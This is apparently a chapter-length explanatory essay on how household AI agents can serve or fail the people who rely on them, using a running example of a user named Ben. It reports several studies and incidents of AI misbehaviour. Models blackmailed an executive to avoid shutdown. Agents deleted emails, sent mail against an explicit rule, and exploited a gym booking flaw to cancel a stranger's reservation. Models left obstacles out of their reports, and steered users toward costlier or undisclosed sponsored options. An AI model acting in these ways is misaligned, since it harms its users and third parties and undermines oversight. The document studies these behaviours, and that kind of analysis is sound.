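| Eight hours replacing lost memory | $240 | $840 | $70 |
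| Two late-payment fees of $30 | $60 | $900 | $75 |

These figures are invented, but they show what an import tool might be worth. A tool that halved the time spent replacing lost memory would save Ben $120 and lower the limit from $75 to $65. Most of the cost would remain because it comes from the work of moving.

What a provider actually charges may also differ from this limit. A provider that charged everyone $75 extra would struggle to attract new customers, and a rival that expected to keep Ben for years might give him several free months to cover his switching costs. Markets like this often have low prices for new customers and higher prices later.

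Ben's sum leaves out harm to other people. If the new agent fails to remind Ana's mother to take her tablets in its first week, she bears the consequences. He may also stay because he fears missing something far more expensive than a late fee. The provider benefits from that fear even if it is exaggerated.

### Severe reliance in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of dependence in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. The researchers, several of whom work for Anthropic, used one AI model to filter out conversations with little bearing on the subject, such as routine technical work, and a stronger one to rate the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". On a test set, more than 95% of the stronger model's ratings came within one level of a human's, which is a fairly loose standard on such a short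 scale.

In this scheme, mild reliance means habitual checking or discomfort without the AI, moderate reliance means difficulty functioning without it, and severe reliance means being unable to function without it. Anthropic reports mild reliance in about 1 in 150 conversations, moderate reliance in roughly 1 in 500, and severe reliance in about 1 in 2,500. At 100 million conversations a day, severe reliance would appear in 40,000 of them.

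Some of these users asked the AI whether to shower or eat first, and some were distressed about message limits. In about a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe reliance, the person seemed to have no working support from other people.

These rates count conversations, so one very dependent person could account for hundreds. The researchers also couldn't follow anyone from one conversation to the next, and they studied a single company's chatbot. A further problem for household agents is that the method detects reliance only if it shows in the conversation. Ben could lose the ability to run his home and never write about it, because an agent that works well gives him no reason to. The study is good evidence that severe reliance on AI exists, but it can't tell us how common it is in homes like his.

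### When access stops

People often notice how much they depend on a service only when it is interrupted. On 20 October 2025, a fault at Amazon's cloud business disrupted Alexa, Ring doorbells and the payment app Venmo, along with many other services. If a household's agent and its fallback run on the same cloud, an outage on this scale can disable both at once.

When a price rises, customers can avoid paying more only if they know their alternatives. When Microsoft added its AI assistant, Copilot, to Microsoft 365, it raised the price of the yearly personal plan in Australia from A$109 to A$159. The country's competition regulator sued in October 2025, alleging that Microsoft had not told some 2.7 million customers about a cheaper plan without Copilot, which they would see only if they began to cancel. Microsoft apologised the following month and offered refunds.

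Genet estimated that she was spending $2,000 to $3,000 a month on computing while she relied heavily on Claude. She ran into usage limits, and after Anthropic restricted some heavy users, she moved more of the work to her own computers, according to Moneywise. These include five Mac Minis and a $10,000 Mac Studio. Few households could afford to do the same.

A suspended account can cut a person off from much more than one service. In 2022 *The New York Times* reported on a father in San Francisco who had photographed his young son's infection for a doctor. Google's systems flagged the pictures as child abuse, and the company closed his account. He lost his email, photos and Google phone number, so he couldn't receive the security codes he needed to log in elsewhere. The police cleared him, but Google did not restore the account. Someone who relied on a household agent tied to a single login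 would lose access to even more.

Providers also withdraw models. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and so many users objected that it brought the model back for paying subscribers within days. It removed GPT-4o again in February 2026. Users kept their accounts and chats, but some lost a model they wanted to keep. Owners of assistive devices have lost more when manufacturers ended support.

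### Banks, accountants and spouses

People have always depended on others to run their lives. Many couldn't file a tax return without an accountant, and some widows and widowers discover they don't know which bank holds the savings. On this view, a household agent is another helper that costs less than most.

Much of this is right. Sharma and colleagues themselves note that losing a skill need not make anyone less free, as with people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) treats delegation as harmless if the helper is reliable and the lost skill matters in few situations. An agent may even be safer than a spouse who keeps everything in their head, because it can leave a record that someone else can use. In Ben's home, the record helps only if Ana can open it.

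Ben's accountant knows about his taxes and his doctor about his health, but his agent may have access to both, along with his messages and his front door. *LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries* (2026) concedes that a single AI provider could end up with a fuller picture of a person than any platform has had. It answers that people can change providers or run open models on their own machines. That is true for Genet, but her kind of independence takes money and a lot of patience.

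A spouse may know just as much, but usually needs Ben too. The provider can lose him and hardly notice.

Human helpers also rarely become unavailable at the same time, so if Ben's accountant falls ill, he can call another. But a provider can change, suspend or lose its service in millions of homes at once, and the people affected would then all be looking for help together.

Banks are the closest comparison, because they also serve millions of people and can freeze an account. But leaving a bank has become easier. In the United Kingdom, the Current Account Switch Service moves a customer's incoming and outgoing payments to a new bank within seven working days, and redirects payments sent to the old account. Nobody offers Ben a similar service for his agent's permissions, routines and memory, although data export and a way to run the home by hand would make leaving somewhat easier.

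## Ways an agent can act against the person it serves

Being able to leave an agent helps Ben only if he notices that it is serving him badly. He may well not notice, because the agent chooses which flights he sees, carries out steps he doesn't watch and then writes the account of what it did.

An agent might work against its user because its provider profits, because training gave it a habit nobody chose, or because it pursues an aim of its own. The remedy depends on the cause. If the provider wants hidden commissions, better training won't help much, and banning those commissions won't correct a habit the agent learned in training.

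### Dearer flights for richer users

An agent steers when it shifts choices toward options the user did not ask for. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) tested whether personal agents do this when no seller is paying for it and nobody has told them to consider the user's wealth. They ran about 325,000 trials on 13 models from four families: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and the open Qwen models.

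The researchers invented 32 users, all called Alex, one for each combination of five traits: well off or struggling, senior or junior job, healthy or chronically ill, settled or disrupted life, and rich or poor neighbourhood. Each of the 16 well-off users therefore has a struggling counterpart with the same other four traits. The agent recommended five options from a fixed list of 200 flights between Denver and Chicago, 200 health insurance plans or 200 doctoral programmes in computer science. In some trials it could first look up the user's profile, and in others it could read up to ten invented emails.

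The main measure is a difference between two averages:

Gap = average price recommended to well-off users − average price recommended to struggling users

The lists, the prices and the wording of the requests were the same for both groups, so any difference in the recommendations can come only from what the agent knew about the user. In one trial, an agent that knew nothing about the user was asked for an affordable flight and recommended a $91 economy ticket. After reading three emails about money, it recommended a $601 business class seat.

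The gaps below come from trials in which the agent could look up the whole profile. A dash marks results that the researchers dropped because the model had made up too many of its options or prices.

| Model | Flights | Insurance, per month | Doctoral programmes, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $92 | $122 | $763 |
| GPT-5 | $107 | $191 | $1,061 |
| GPT-5-mini | $74 | $124 | $2,647 |
| GPT-5-nano | $13 | $56 | $1,622 |
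| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $284 | $3,467 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $176 | $151 | $2,406 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $141 | $158 | $2,322 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $217 | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $145 | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | $112 | – | – |
| Qwen3.5-35B | $141 | $133 | $3,827 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | $138 | $195 | $2,872 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | $14 | $17 | −$2,056 |

Eight of the 13 models systematically recommended more expensive options to well-off users in every domain with usable results. More capable models were no safer, since Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest effect. Personal information raised prices for well-off users more than it lowered them for struggling users. Compared with agents that knew nothing about the user, agents with personal information recommended flights that cost an average of $85 more for well-off users and $51 less for struggling users. For insurance, the differences were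 $172 a month more for well-off users and $14 less for struggling users.

A gap between richer and poorer users doesn't show that anyone was worse off. The researchers acknowledge that richer people may want the more expensive option. One of the study's invented emails mentions capital gains of $847,000, and a human assistant who read it might also look at business class first. No real people took part in the study, so nobody could say whether the agent's guess was welcome.

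The results are harder to excuse in trials where users asked for the cheapest flight. Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to well-off users and $128 to struggling ones, though the cheapest flight on the list cost $91. Each figure averages five recommendations, so even a perfect agent would average a little above $91, but far less than $336. The models seldom mentioned that they had weighed anything besides price. Priyanshu and colleagues suspect that an agent given a user's profile interprets "cheapest" as the cheapest option that user would be comfortable with.

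This was by far the worst result among the three models with results broken down by request. For the same request, the gap was $21 for GPT-5 and $20 for Claude Opus 4.8. Opus therefore did nearly all of its steering when users hadn't asked for a low price.

Asking for a flight under $200 worked better than describing the price with a word. The gap came close to zero for most of the capable models, though again not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. This is partly because an agent that obeys the limit can choose only between $91 and $200, so its gap can't exceed $109 whatever it believes about the user. A limit still doesn't make the agent look for the best price below it, and Ben has to know roughly what a flight should cost before he can set one.

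Hiding information about the user mostly failed to reduce the gaps. When the researchers hid the user's finances, the flight gaps fell to almost nothing. But when they hid the user's job, GPT-5.5's insurance gap rose by 40%, from $122 to $171 a month, and the gaps for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 rose by 13% and 12%. The agents could still see the financial profile and presumably relied on it more.

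Limiting how many emails an agent could open sometimes backfired too. Claude Opus 4.8's flight gap was $59 with the full inbox and $248 when it could open only two emails. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the same pattern, and in 97% of its two-email trials it opened the two emails about money. Ben can't easily use the one block that worked, because his agent has to read his bank account to do its job.

Training is the most likely cause of these results. The provider's commercial interest is a poor explanation, since nobody in the experiment earned anything from a more expensive ticket, and so is an aim of the agent's own, since it is hard to see what a model would gain from business class. The GPT, Gemini and Qwen models largely agreed on which of the 32 users should get more expensive suggestions, and separate companies are unlikely to have planted the same bias on purpose. But the companies all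 train their models on human writing, in which rich people buy expensive things, and they all train their agents to use whatever tools they have. The study didn't test either explanation. It did find that the habit is avoidable, since GPT-5-nano looked up the user's finances in 87% of trials but hardly used them when choosing flights.

All of the trials had one user and one short request. In a shared home, an agent could also base a choice on the wrong person's wealth, which the study didn't cover. For example, an agent that has read Ben's payslips could pick insurance for Ana's mother with a premium that suits his income.

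### Steering for a sponsor

Companies can also steer agents on purpose. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, a study from Princeton and the University of Washington, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 models act as a travel site's booking assistant. The site's instructions named a few sponsoring airlines and encouraged the model to favour them, but left the decision to it. When a user asked for a flight, the model could offer a cheap one or a sponsored one that cost almost twice as much.

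Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. As in the experiments without sponsors, richer-looking users fared worse. Models recommended the sponsored flight to them 64% of the time on average, compared with 49% for poorer-looking users. Some models recommended the more expensive flight even when the user could afford only the cheap one. The average rate in those trials was 21%.

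To find out what drove the choice, the researchers varied the user's wealth and the site's commission, and fitted a formula to the results:

Probability of recommending the sponsored flight = σ(α + β × (cheap price − sponsored price) ÷ wealth + γ × commission)

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. α is the model's general inclination toward the sponsored flight, and β and γ are the weights it gives to the user's costs and the site's income. Nearly all the models had a clear inclination toward the sponsored flight, and most took some account of the user's costs. They responded much less consistently to the commission. Wu and colleagues note that a model that already recommends the sponsored flight nearly every time has little room to respond. Still, the models seem to be following a hint more than calculating the company's profit.

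In another experiment, the user had already chosen an airline and asked the assistant to book it. Grok 4.1 Fast brought up a sponsored alternative every time, and GPT-5.1 did so in 81% to 94% of trials, depending on the user and the amount of reasoning. The researchers found no false statements about the flights, but when the models mentioned a sponsored flight, they didn't disclose the sponsorship about 65% of the time. Claude 4.5 Opus, which served its users comparatively well on price, almost never disclosed it.

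The researchers also told models to promote payday lenders, which make short, very expensive loans, if this would benefit the user. A user in serious money trouble then asked for advice. Claude 4.5 Opus recommended the lenders in at most 1% of trials, while every other model they tested did so in at least 60%. The sponsor's instruction had the same commercial motive and wording for all the models, so the difference must come from how the companies built and trained them.

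In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments with ten open models and two from OpenAI. The two OpenAI models named a payday lender in all 200 trials. The flight results broadly agreed with the original, although GPT-4o chose the sponsored flight 45% of the time, compared with about 71% implied by the original figures. Such measurements are fragile. The researchers first measured a rate of 4.7% for sponsored flights because the grading model ran out of space before it gave a verdict.

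The paper's most useful finding is that users can easily defend themselves by asking for a neutral comparison table first. This request cut the rate of sponsored recommendations from 46.9% to 1.0% in the ten open models and from 53% to zero in the OpenAI models. Ben could add it to his standing instructions. It would help less if the agent buys things on its own, because nobody would read the table.

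Those studies count what models recommend, while *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured what people then choose. Its 2,012 participants picked an e-book from a real catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were secretly sponsored.

| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Ordinary search, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
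| Chatbot, sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% |

A random pick would be a sponsored book about 20% of the time, so position on the page had little effect on people's choices, while conversation had a large one. The drop from adding labels was too small to rule out chance. Of the people the chatbot persuaded without labels, fewer than a quarter reported any bias. The five models in the study, including Claude Opus 4.5, were about equally persuasive when given a direct order.

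It is less clear whether the buyers lost anything. Given the choice between their book and a dollar, persuaded participants kept the book about as often as everyone else, and most stuck to that decision after the researchers explained the trick. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) distinguishes more generally between a model's choice of a product and a benefit or loss to the person. The stakes are low with an e-book but higher with a payday loan.

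These experiments show how a model behaves once it receives a sponsor's wishes, but not whether any particular household agent receives them. Meta's planned fee on sales through Muse gives the company a reason to steer users, but the fee affects them only if someone lets it influence the agent's instructions, its training or the list of shops it searches. Some providers have written rules against parts of this. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for model behavior, prohibited models from pursuing revenue for OpenAI as a goal. Anthropic's constitution for Claude (2026) lets businesses restrict what Claude does for their customers but not turn it against those customers. A travel site that asks its assistant to mention partner airlines first could probably comply with both, whereas a legal duty of loyalty would at least require the site to disclose the conflict of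 interest.

### Doing more than the user asked

Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, had told her OpenClaw agent to confirm with her before acting on her email. After it behaved well on a small test inbox, she ran it on her real one in February 2026, and it began deleting messages rapidly. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was on. She called this a "rookie mistake" (Ahmed, 2026, *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*). The real inbox was far larger than the test one, and her instruction seems to have been lost during compaction, when an agent shortens the earlier part of a long session to make room for more.

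Accounts differ on how much the agent deleted. AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* says only that the agent tried to delete her emails and ignored repeated commands to stop. It had lost track of her instruction. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports that it afterwards produced an apology and a promise that this would not happen again.

The deletions seem to have resulted from an ordinary design fault. Yue had an approval step, but it existed only as a sentence in a conversation that the software could shorten. Nobody profited from the deletions, and the agent didn't need an aim of its own to make them.

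Jesse Genet gave one of her household agents access to her inbox with one rule, never to send emails on her behalf. When she later complained about an email she didn't want to write, the agent sent it, Moneywise reports. Lost memory may explain this case too, or the agent may have taken her complaint as a request. Companies train agents to finish tasks and infer what people want, and that training could teach a model to give a hint more weight than a rule. A read-only mail connection would have stopped the email either way.

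In August 2026 an agent went too far in its user's favour. An Australian called Andrew had asked his OpenClaw assistant to book a gym class, and it found a flaw in the booking system that let it reserve classes months beyond the normal limit. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that when he asked it to move him up a waiting list, it discovered that any user could cancel anyone else's reservation. It cancelled the reservation of the person at the top of the list, which moved Andrew from fourth place to third. Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* (2026) reports that he asked the agent to put the person back, but it couldn't. Willison (2026) identifies the underlying model as Anthropic's Opus 4.6.

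Australia's cyber security agency, ASD (2026), classifies the case as specification gaming, achieving the stated goal by a route the user never intended. Careful wording is a weak defence because, as Engadget points out, nobody thinks to add "without hacking anything" to a request for a gym class. The agency advises people to keep agents to low-risk tasks, avoid giving them broad access, and approve their actions, especially those that may affect other people. Giving an agent the bank login and control of the front-door lock falls well outside that advice.

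At home, Ana is in roughly the same position as the stranger at the gym. She isn't giving the agent instructions, and she may be an obstacle to its goal. If Ben asks the agent for a free Saturday, the quickest way to provide one may be to move Ana's appointment.

Newer models are less likely to exceed their permissions in tests. OpenAI tested its models on tasks that were hard or impossible to complete within the permitted limits, without the extra safeguards used in its released products. GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its permissions in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, did so in none. In simulated browsing and office work, OpenAI also found the newer model much less likely to make unauthorised transactions, lose data or take more access than it needed. Such a large difference between one company's models suggests that overreach depends heavily on training, though a model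 can also learn to pass one kind of test and still fail in a less controlled setting. The staff complaints about Muse's unauthorised booking came two months after GPT-6 Astra's release and concerned a different company's agent.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports a further drop in improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to fail to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, made these omissions much rarer.

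At home, an omission can do as much damage as an unauthorised action. Suppose Ben's agent has to renew the home insurance and can't find last year's policy, so it guesses the value of the contents and reports that the house is insured, without mentioning the guess. It has broken no rule about spending or access. Ben would have looked for the policy if he had known, and he may find out only when he makes a claim.

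### The blackmail experiment

The best-known evidence that an AI model might threaten its user comes from *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Anthropic. It put 16 models in charge of email at an invented company. The emails showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

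The researchers had written the story so that blackmail was almost the only option, and they knew of no real case of it at the time. Telling the models not to do such things reduced the threats but didn't end them. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive far more often when it wrote that the situation was real than when it wrote that it was a test.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) reports that later Claude models stopped doing this, and that every model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has had a perfect score on the test. However, the test is now famous and newer models often recognise when they are being tested, so these scores are weaker evidence than perfect scores on a new story would be.

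Of the behaviour in this section, the blackmail looks most like an agent pursuing its own aims. The threats served the model's survival or the goal it had, and no company wanted them. Anthropic attributes the behaviour mainly to internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation, and says later training failed to correct it. On that account, the model was imitating AI characters it had read about. The executive is threatened either way, but the explanation affects the remedy, because a company can train a model out of behaviour it has learned by imitation.

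A household agent would have plenty of information it could use to threaten the person it serves. It reads Ben's messages, has access to his spending records and could probably work out what he hides from Ana. This gives it the means for leverage over him, but he is protected because current models seem to have no use for any concession he could make.

### When an agent may refuse

Refusing is the mildest way to act against a user's wishes, and sometimes the right one. If Ben asks his agent to forge Ana's signature on a loan application, the agent should refuse. Anthropic's constitution describes its model, Claude, as a conscientious objector in such cases. Claude may decline a task it finds wrong, even if the request comes from Anthropic, but it has to do so openly. It needn't give its reasons, but it must not pretend to help while deliberately doing a worse job. Whatever a business has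 instructed, Claude should tell users what it won't help with so that they can look elsewhere.

Whether the agent refuses openly matters a good deal to someone who depends on it. After an open refusal, Ben has to spend time doing the job himself, but he could miss the deadline if the agent hides its refusal.

An agent can also do harm by objecting partway through a task. For example, an agent that cancels the old home insurance and then objects to the new policy's terms leaves the house uninsured. Under the constitution, Claude should preferably raise its doubts before it starts, since a half-finished task can be worse than one that is finished or never begun.

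An agent's refusals often come from its provider's interests. The early ChatGPT agent refused to make bank transfers, which protected users from expensive mistakes and presumably the company from complaints. A user can accept a rule like that if they know about it when they set up the agent, but they are worse off if the provider adds it in an update the night before the rent is due.

### When an agent may report its user

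When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it also found that the model sometimes responded to evidence of serious wrongdoing by locking users out of systems or writing to the press and the police. The model had been given access to email and a prompt that encouraged bold action. Anthropic had invented the evidence for the test, and part of the difficulty is that a model reading an inbox can't easily tell real evidence from a planted message.

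OpenAI and Anthropic now both publish rules against whistleblowing by their models. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) bars its models from acting as enforcers of law or morality, and lists whistleblowing as an example. Anthropic's constitution instructs Claude to rule out reporting to outsiders without authorisation, at least for now. Anthropic's reasons are that Claude's judgement isn't good enough yet, that mistakes would do serious harm, and that society has no arrangements for handling reports from an AI. Anthropic accepts that such reporting could be justified in principle.

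The case for reporting is strongest in the home. A cleaner who saw signs that someone was beating a child would be right to call for help, and an agent may see more than a cleaner does. But agents could work in so many homes that even rare mistakes would affect many families. If agents in 10 million households made one false report per 10,000 households each year, a very low rate for software that has only people's messages and purchases as evidence, they would still send the authorities to 1,000 innocent families. People who feared a report might also hide information the agent needs, such as a relapse or a debt.

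These rules mostly cover what the agent owes the person giving it instructions, and in Ana's home that person is Ben. The agent may refuse to help him deceive her, and under Anthropic's constitution it should take some account of her interests, but nothing obliges it to warn her.

The rules also bind only the model, so the company that runs it can still report a user. OpenAI said in 2025 that its staff may pass a conversation to the police if they see an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. American law requires online services to report child abuse images they become aware of, and after such a report, police investigated the father in San Francisco who lost his Google account. Companies also face criticism for not reporting users. After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026, it emerged that OpenAI had banned the attacker's account months earlier without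 telling the police, and the company promised to change its criteria for such reports. To find out who might learn what his agent reads, Ben should check the provider's privacy policy as well as the model's rules of conduct.

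## The power users gain over companies and over the agent

An agent that reads Ben's gas bill can also dispute it. Many companies earn money from customers who never get round to comparing prices, cancelling or complaining, and an agent can do all three for Ben while taking very little of his time.

### When a complaint becomes worth making

Suppose the phone company wrongly charges Ben $20. He thinks that a call would have a 60% chance of getting the money back and would take 40 minutes. Complaining pays only if:

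Chance of success × refund > time spent × value of that time

The left side is $12. If Ben values his time at $30 an hour, the right side is $20, so he doesn't complain about the charge. If an agent writes the complaint and Ben spends three minutes checking it, the right side falls to $1.50, so he complains.

Companies can make a lot of money from customers who don't review their subscriptions. *Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2023) studies what happens when a bank replaces a customer's card, which forces the customer to decide again whether to keep paying for a subscription. Many cancel at that point. The paper estimates that inattention raises sellers' revenue by between 14% and more than 200%, depending on the service. An agent that lists Ben's subscriptions every month would prompt the same decision far more often.

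In Emerson's terms, the agent lowers Ben's dependence on his suppliers because it makes alternatives easier to find. It also makes his threat to leave more believable, since he no longer has to spend a Saturday switching.

Researchers at the universities of Manchester, Queensland, Oxford, Cambridge and Heriot-Watt apply this argument to people who struggle most with companies and public services. *AI could rebalance power between people and the services they use* (Stafford, 2026) explains that illness, money trouble, a language barrier or complicated information can overwhelm almost anyone. Organisations have been the main users of technology in their dealings with the public, but a personal agent could interpret the information, suggest choices and pass on the person's decision. The researchers describe four roles for it, from organising everyday services to protecting the user's interests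 and warning of risks. Their examples include an older person choosing an energy tariff and a parent claiming benefits.

The study builds a framework from earlier research on customers, vulnerability and AI, and doesn't test an agent on anyone. Its argument also depends on the agent representing the user, which the experiments on steering give reason to doubt. Ana's mother, who would gain a lot from help with tariffs, is the person in the house least able to set up an agent or catch its mistakes. Most of the evidence for savings is anecdotal, such as the posts from Muse users about lower internet bills. People whose bills stayed the same had less reason to post.

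Consumer Reports' *Building Consumer Agency* suggests that agents could also spot patterns across many customers and organise those customers to act together. If thousands of agents found the same wrongful fee, the company could no longer treat each complaint as an isolated mistake. This is still a proposal, but it would give customers power that none of them has alone.

Some of the gains from haggling may not last. A broadband company can afford to offer 30% off to people who threaten to leave because most customers never do. If everyone's agent makes the threat, the company will probably cut the discount, and it may also lower the standard price, which would help people who never haggle. In the meantime, households without agents may be paying for the discounts that agents get for others.

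### Agents that trade with agents

The best test with real people and real goods is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. Each employee's agent had $100 to spend. For a week, the agents posted offers and haggled in the office's messaging system without asking anyone for approval.

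Anthropic ran four copies of this market at the same time. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model. The employees didn't know that the models differed. They exchanged goods only for the deals made in one of the all-Opus markets, where agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

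In the mixed markets, people with Opus made about two more deals each than people with Haiku. To measure the effect on prices, the researchers looked at 161 items that sold in at least two of the four markets. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The average price was about $20, so a weaker agent cost its user roughly an eighth of the price.

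| | Opus 4.5 | Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Price the agent got for a lab-grown ruby | $65 | $35 |
| Price the agent got for a broken folding bike | $65 | $38 |
| Average price the agent paid to an Opus seller | $18.63 | $24.18 |
| Fairness of its deals (4 = fair to both sides) | 4.05 | 4.06 |

The third row may exaggerate the difference, because the two kinds of buyer didn't always buy the same things.

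People with the weaker agent did worse but rated their deals just as fair. Twenty-eight employees had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. After seeing the results of all four markets, 17 of them preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that could easily come from chance. Ben would see only one result, so he would be even less likely to notice that a better agent could have sold his bike for $27 more.

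Telling the agent to bargain hard didn't help either. Buyers who did this paid no less. Sellers who did it got about $6 more per item, but almost all of this came from the higher asking prices they had named in their interviews.

The mixed markets were simulations, so nobody in the study lost money to a stronger agent. The participants were colleagues who had volunteered, and Anthropic sells both models. Still, random assignment makes it hard to attribute the price gap to anything but the models. If the $2.45 saving carried over to Ben's shopping, a better agent that cost $20 more a month would pay for itself if he made at least nine purchases a month. A household that buys less might sensibly keep the weaker agent and keep paying more for each item.

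*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) simulated sales in which agents acted for both the shops and the customers. It also found that some models got much better deals than others. Some agents made mistakes that a person would probably avoid, such as spending more than the customer's budget.

An agent can also fail before it starts to bargain. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), by a team mostly from Microsoft, describes a simulated market for Mexican restaurants and building contractors, all with invented data. A customer's agent could search for businesses, message them, receive offers and pay. The strongest models came close to the best possible result for customers, but only when the search worked perfectly, and they did much worse as the market grew. Every model strongly favoured the first offer it received, which made a quick response 10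 to 30 times as valuable to a business as a better offer.

If Ben's agent also tends to accept the first offer, the plumber whose software replies fastest gets the job. Ben could tell the agent to get three quotes before accepting one, which would protect him much as a comparison table protects him from sponsored flights. Bansal and colleagues tested models from 2025, though, and newer ones may be less likely to take the first offer.

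A company will often have the advantage in these negotiations. It can spread the cost of an excellent sales agent over millions of sales. It may also negotiate with the same popular household agent thousands of times a day and learn which opening price that agent tends to accept. Ben's best chance is against companies that still rely on long phone queues, because a long wait won't make his agent hang up.

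### Shops that shut agents out

A company can avoid comparison and haggling by refusing to deal with agents at all. Amazon has gone furthest, suing the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over its Comet browser, which includes an assistant that can shop for the user. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025) reports that Amazon accused Perplexity of computer fraud for not disclosing when Comet was shopping on someone's behalf.

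A court ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of Amazon accounts in March 2026, but an appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, paused the order before it took effect. On 4 August it threw the order out. The decision rests on how Comet works, which Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, sets out:

1. The browser runs on the user's own computer and loads Amazon's pages as any browser would.
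2. The assistant takes screenshots of those pages and sends them to Perplexity.
3. Perplexity's servers send back instructions about where to go next.

Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The appeals court judges held that Perplexity's assistant is a tool and that the person using it, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers, so Amazon was unlikely to win against Perplexity under federal and Californian computer crime laws. They also wrote that banning the assistant "would impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

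Amazon asked the court to reconsider, arguing that website owners should be able to set the terms on which potentially destructive agents enter their systems, and that they are best placed to guard against the damage (MLex, 2026). The court refused on 10 September. Amazon's worry about damage has some basis, as the gym assistant that cancelled a stranger's booking shows.

Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law, having begun to block Muse the evening before. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) lists Amazon's objections: Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing, seems to store customers' logins, and bypasses the personalised parts of the shop. The first two are reasonable security concerns. The third is more revealing, because a customer might use an agent precisely to avoid a page designed to sell them more.

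The August ruling may not protect Muse. Comet runs on the user's machine, but Muse runs in Meta's data centres, so a court could decide that Meta is accessing Amazon's site. The ruling doesn't fully protect users either, because it leaves Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service. If Perplexity isn't the one accessing the site, Ben is, and in comments published with *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against the customers themselves.

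Shopify, whose software runs many online shops, made a different choice and welcomed Muse, according to Goswami (2026) in *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents*. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon also plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI. Some blocks are accidental because websites can mistake agents for scraping programs, as Parvez (2026) notes in *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web*.

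Ben can still look at Amazon himself, but his agent's comparison leaves out the world's largest online shop. Large shops can block agents because most customers will come anyway, whereas a small shop that did so might lose the sale. Agents therefore help households least against the companies that already have the most power over them.

### Prices that vary by customer

Prices are also harder to compare if shoppers see different ones. In 2025 the think tank Groundwork Collaborative and its partners had 437 volunteers check grocery prices on the delivery service Instacart. About three quarters of the items had more than one price at the same shop at the same time, with differences of up to 23%. Instacart said it varied the prices at random, without using personal data, and it stopped these price tests that December. But a company that can show different people different prices could also base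 them on what each person seems willing to pay.

An agent could help here by checking the price from several accounts, or without logging in. But it could also make things worse by revealing Ben's budget while haggling. A shop that recognises the agent can also guess something about Ben because he pays for an expensive one. To protect him, the agent has to keep the most he would pay secret, even when the seller's agent asks for it.

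### What Ben can order, revoke and delete

Ben also has power over the agent. He can give it instructions, take away its access, delete its memory and replace it with another agent. The provider limits most of these powers.

OpenAI's Model Spec ranks the company's own rules first, then the instructions of a business that builds on its models, then the user's. Anthropic's constitution generally sets the same order of trust, although it gives users some protections that a business can't remove. Ben can therefore usually add restrictions to his agent, such as never spending more than $50, but he can't make it exceed the provider's limits. If the provider limits bank transfers, that limit still applies even when Ben tells the agent to ignore it.

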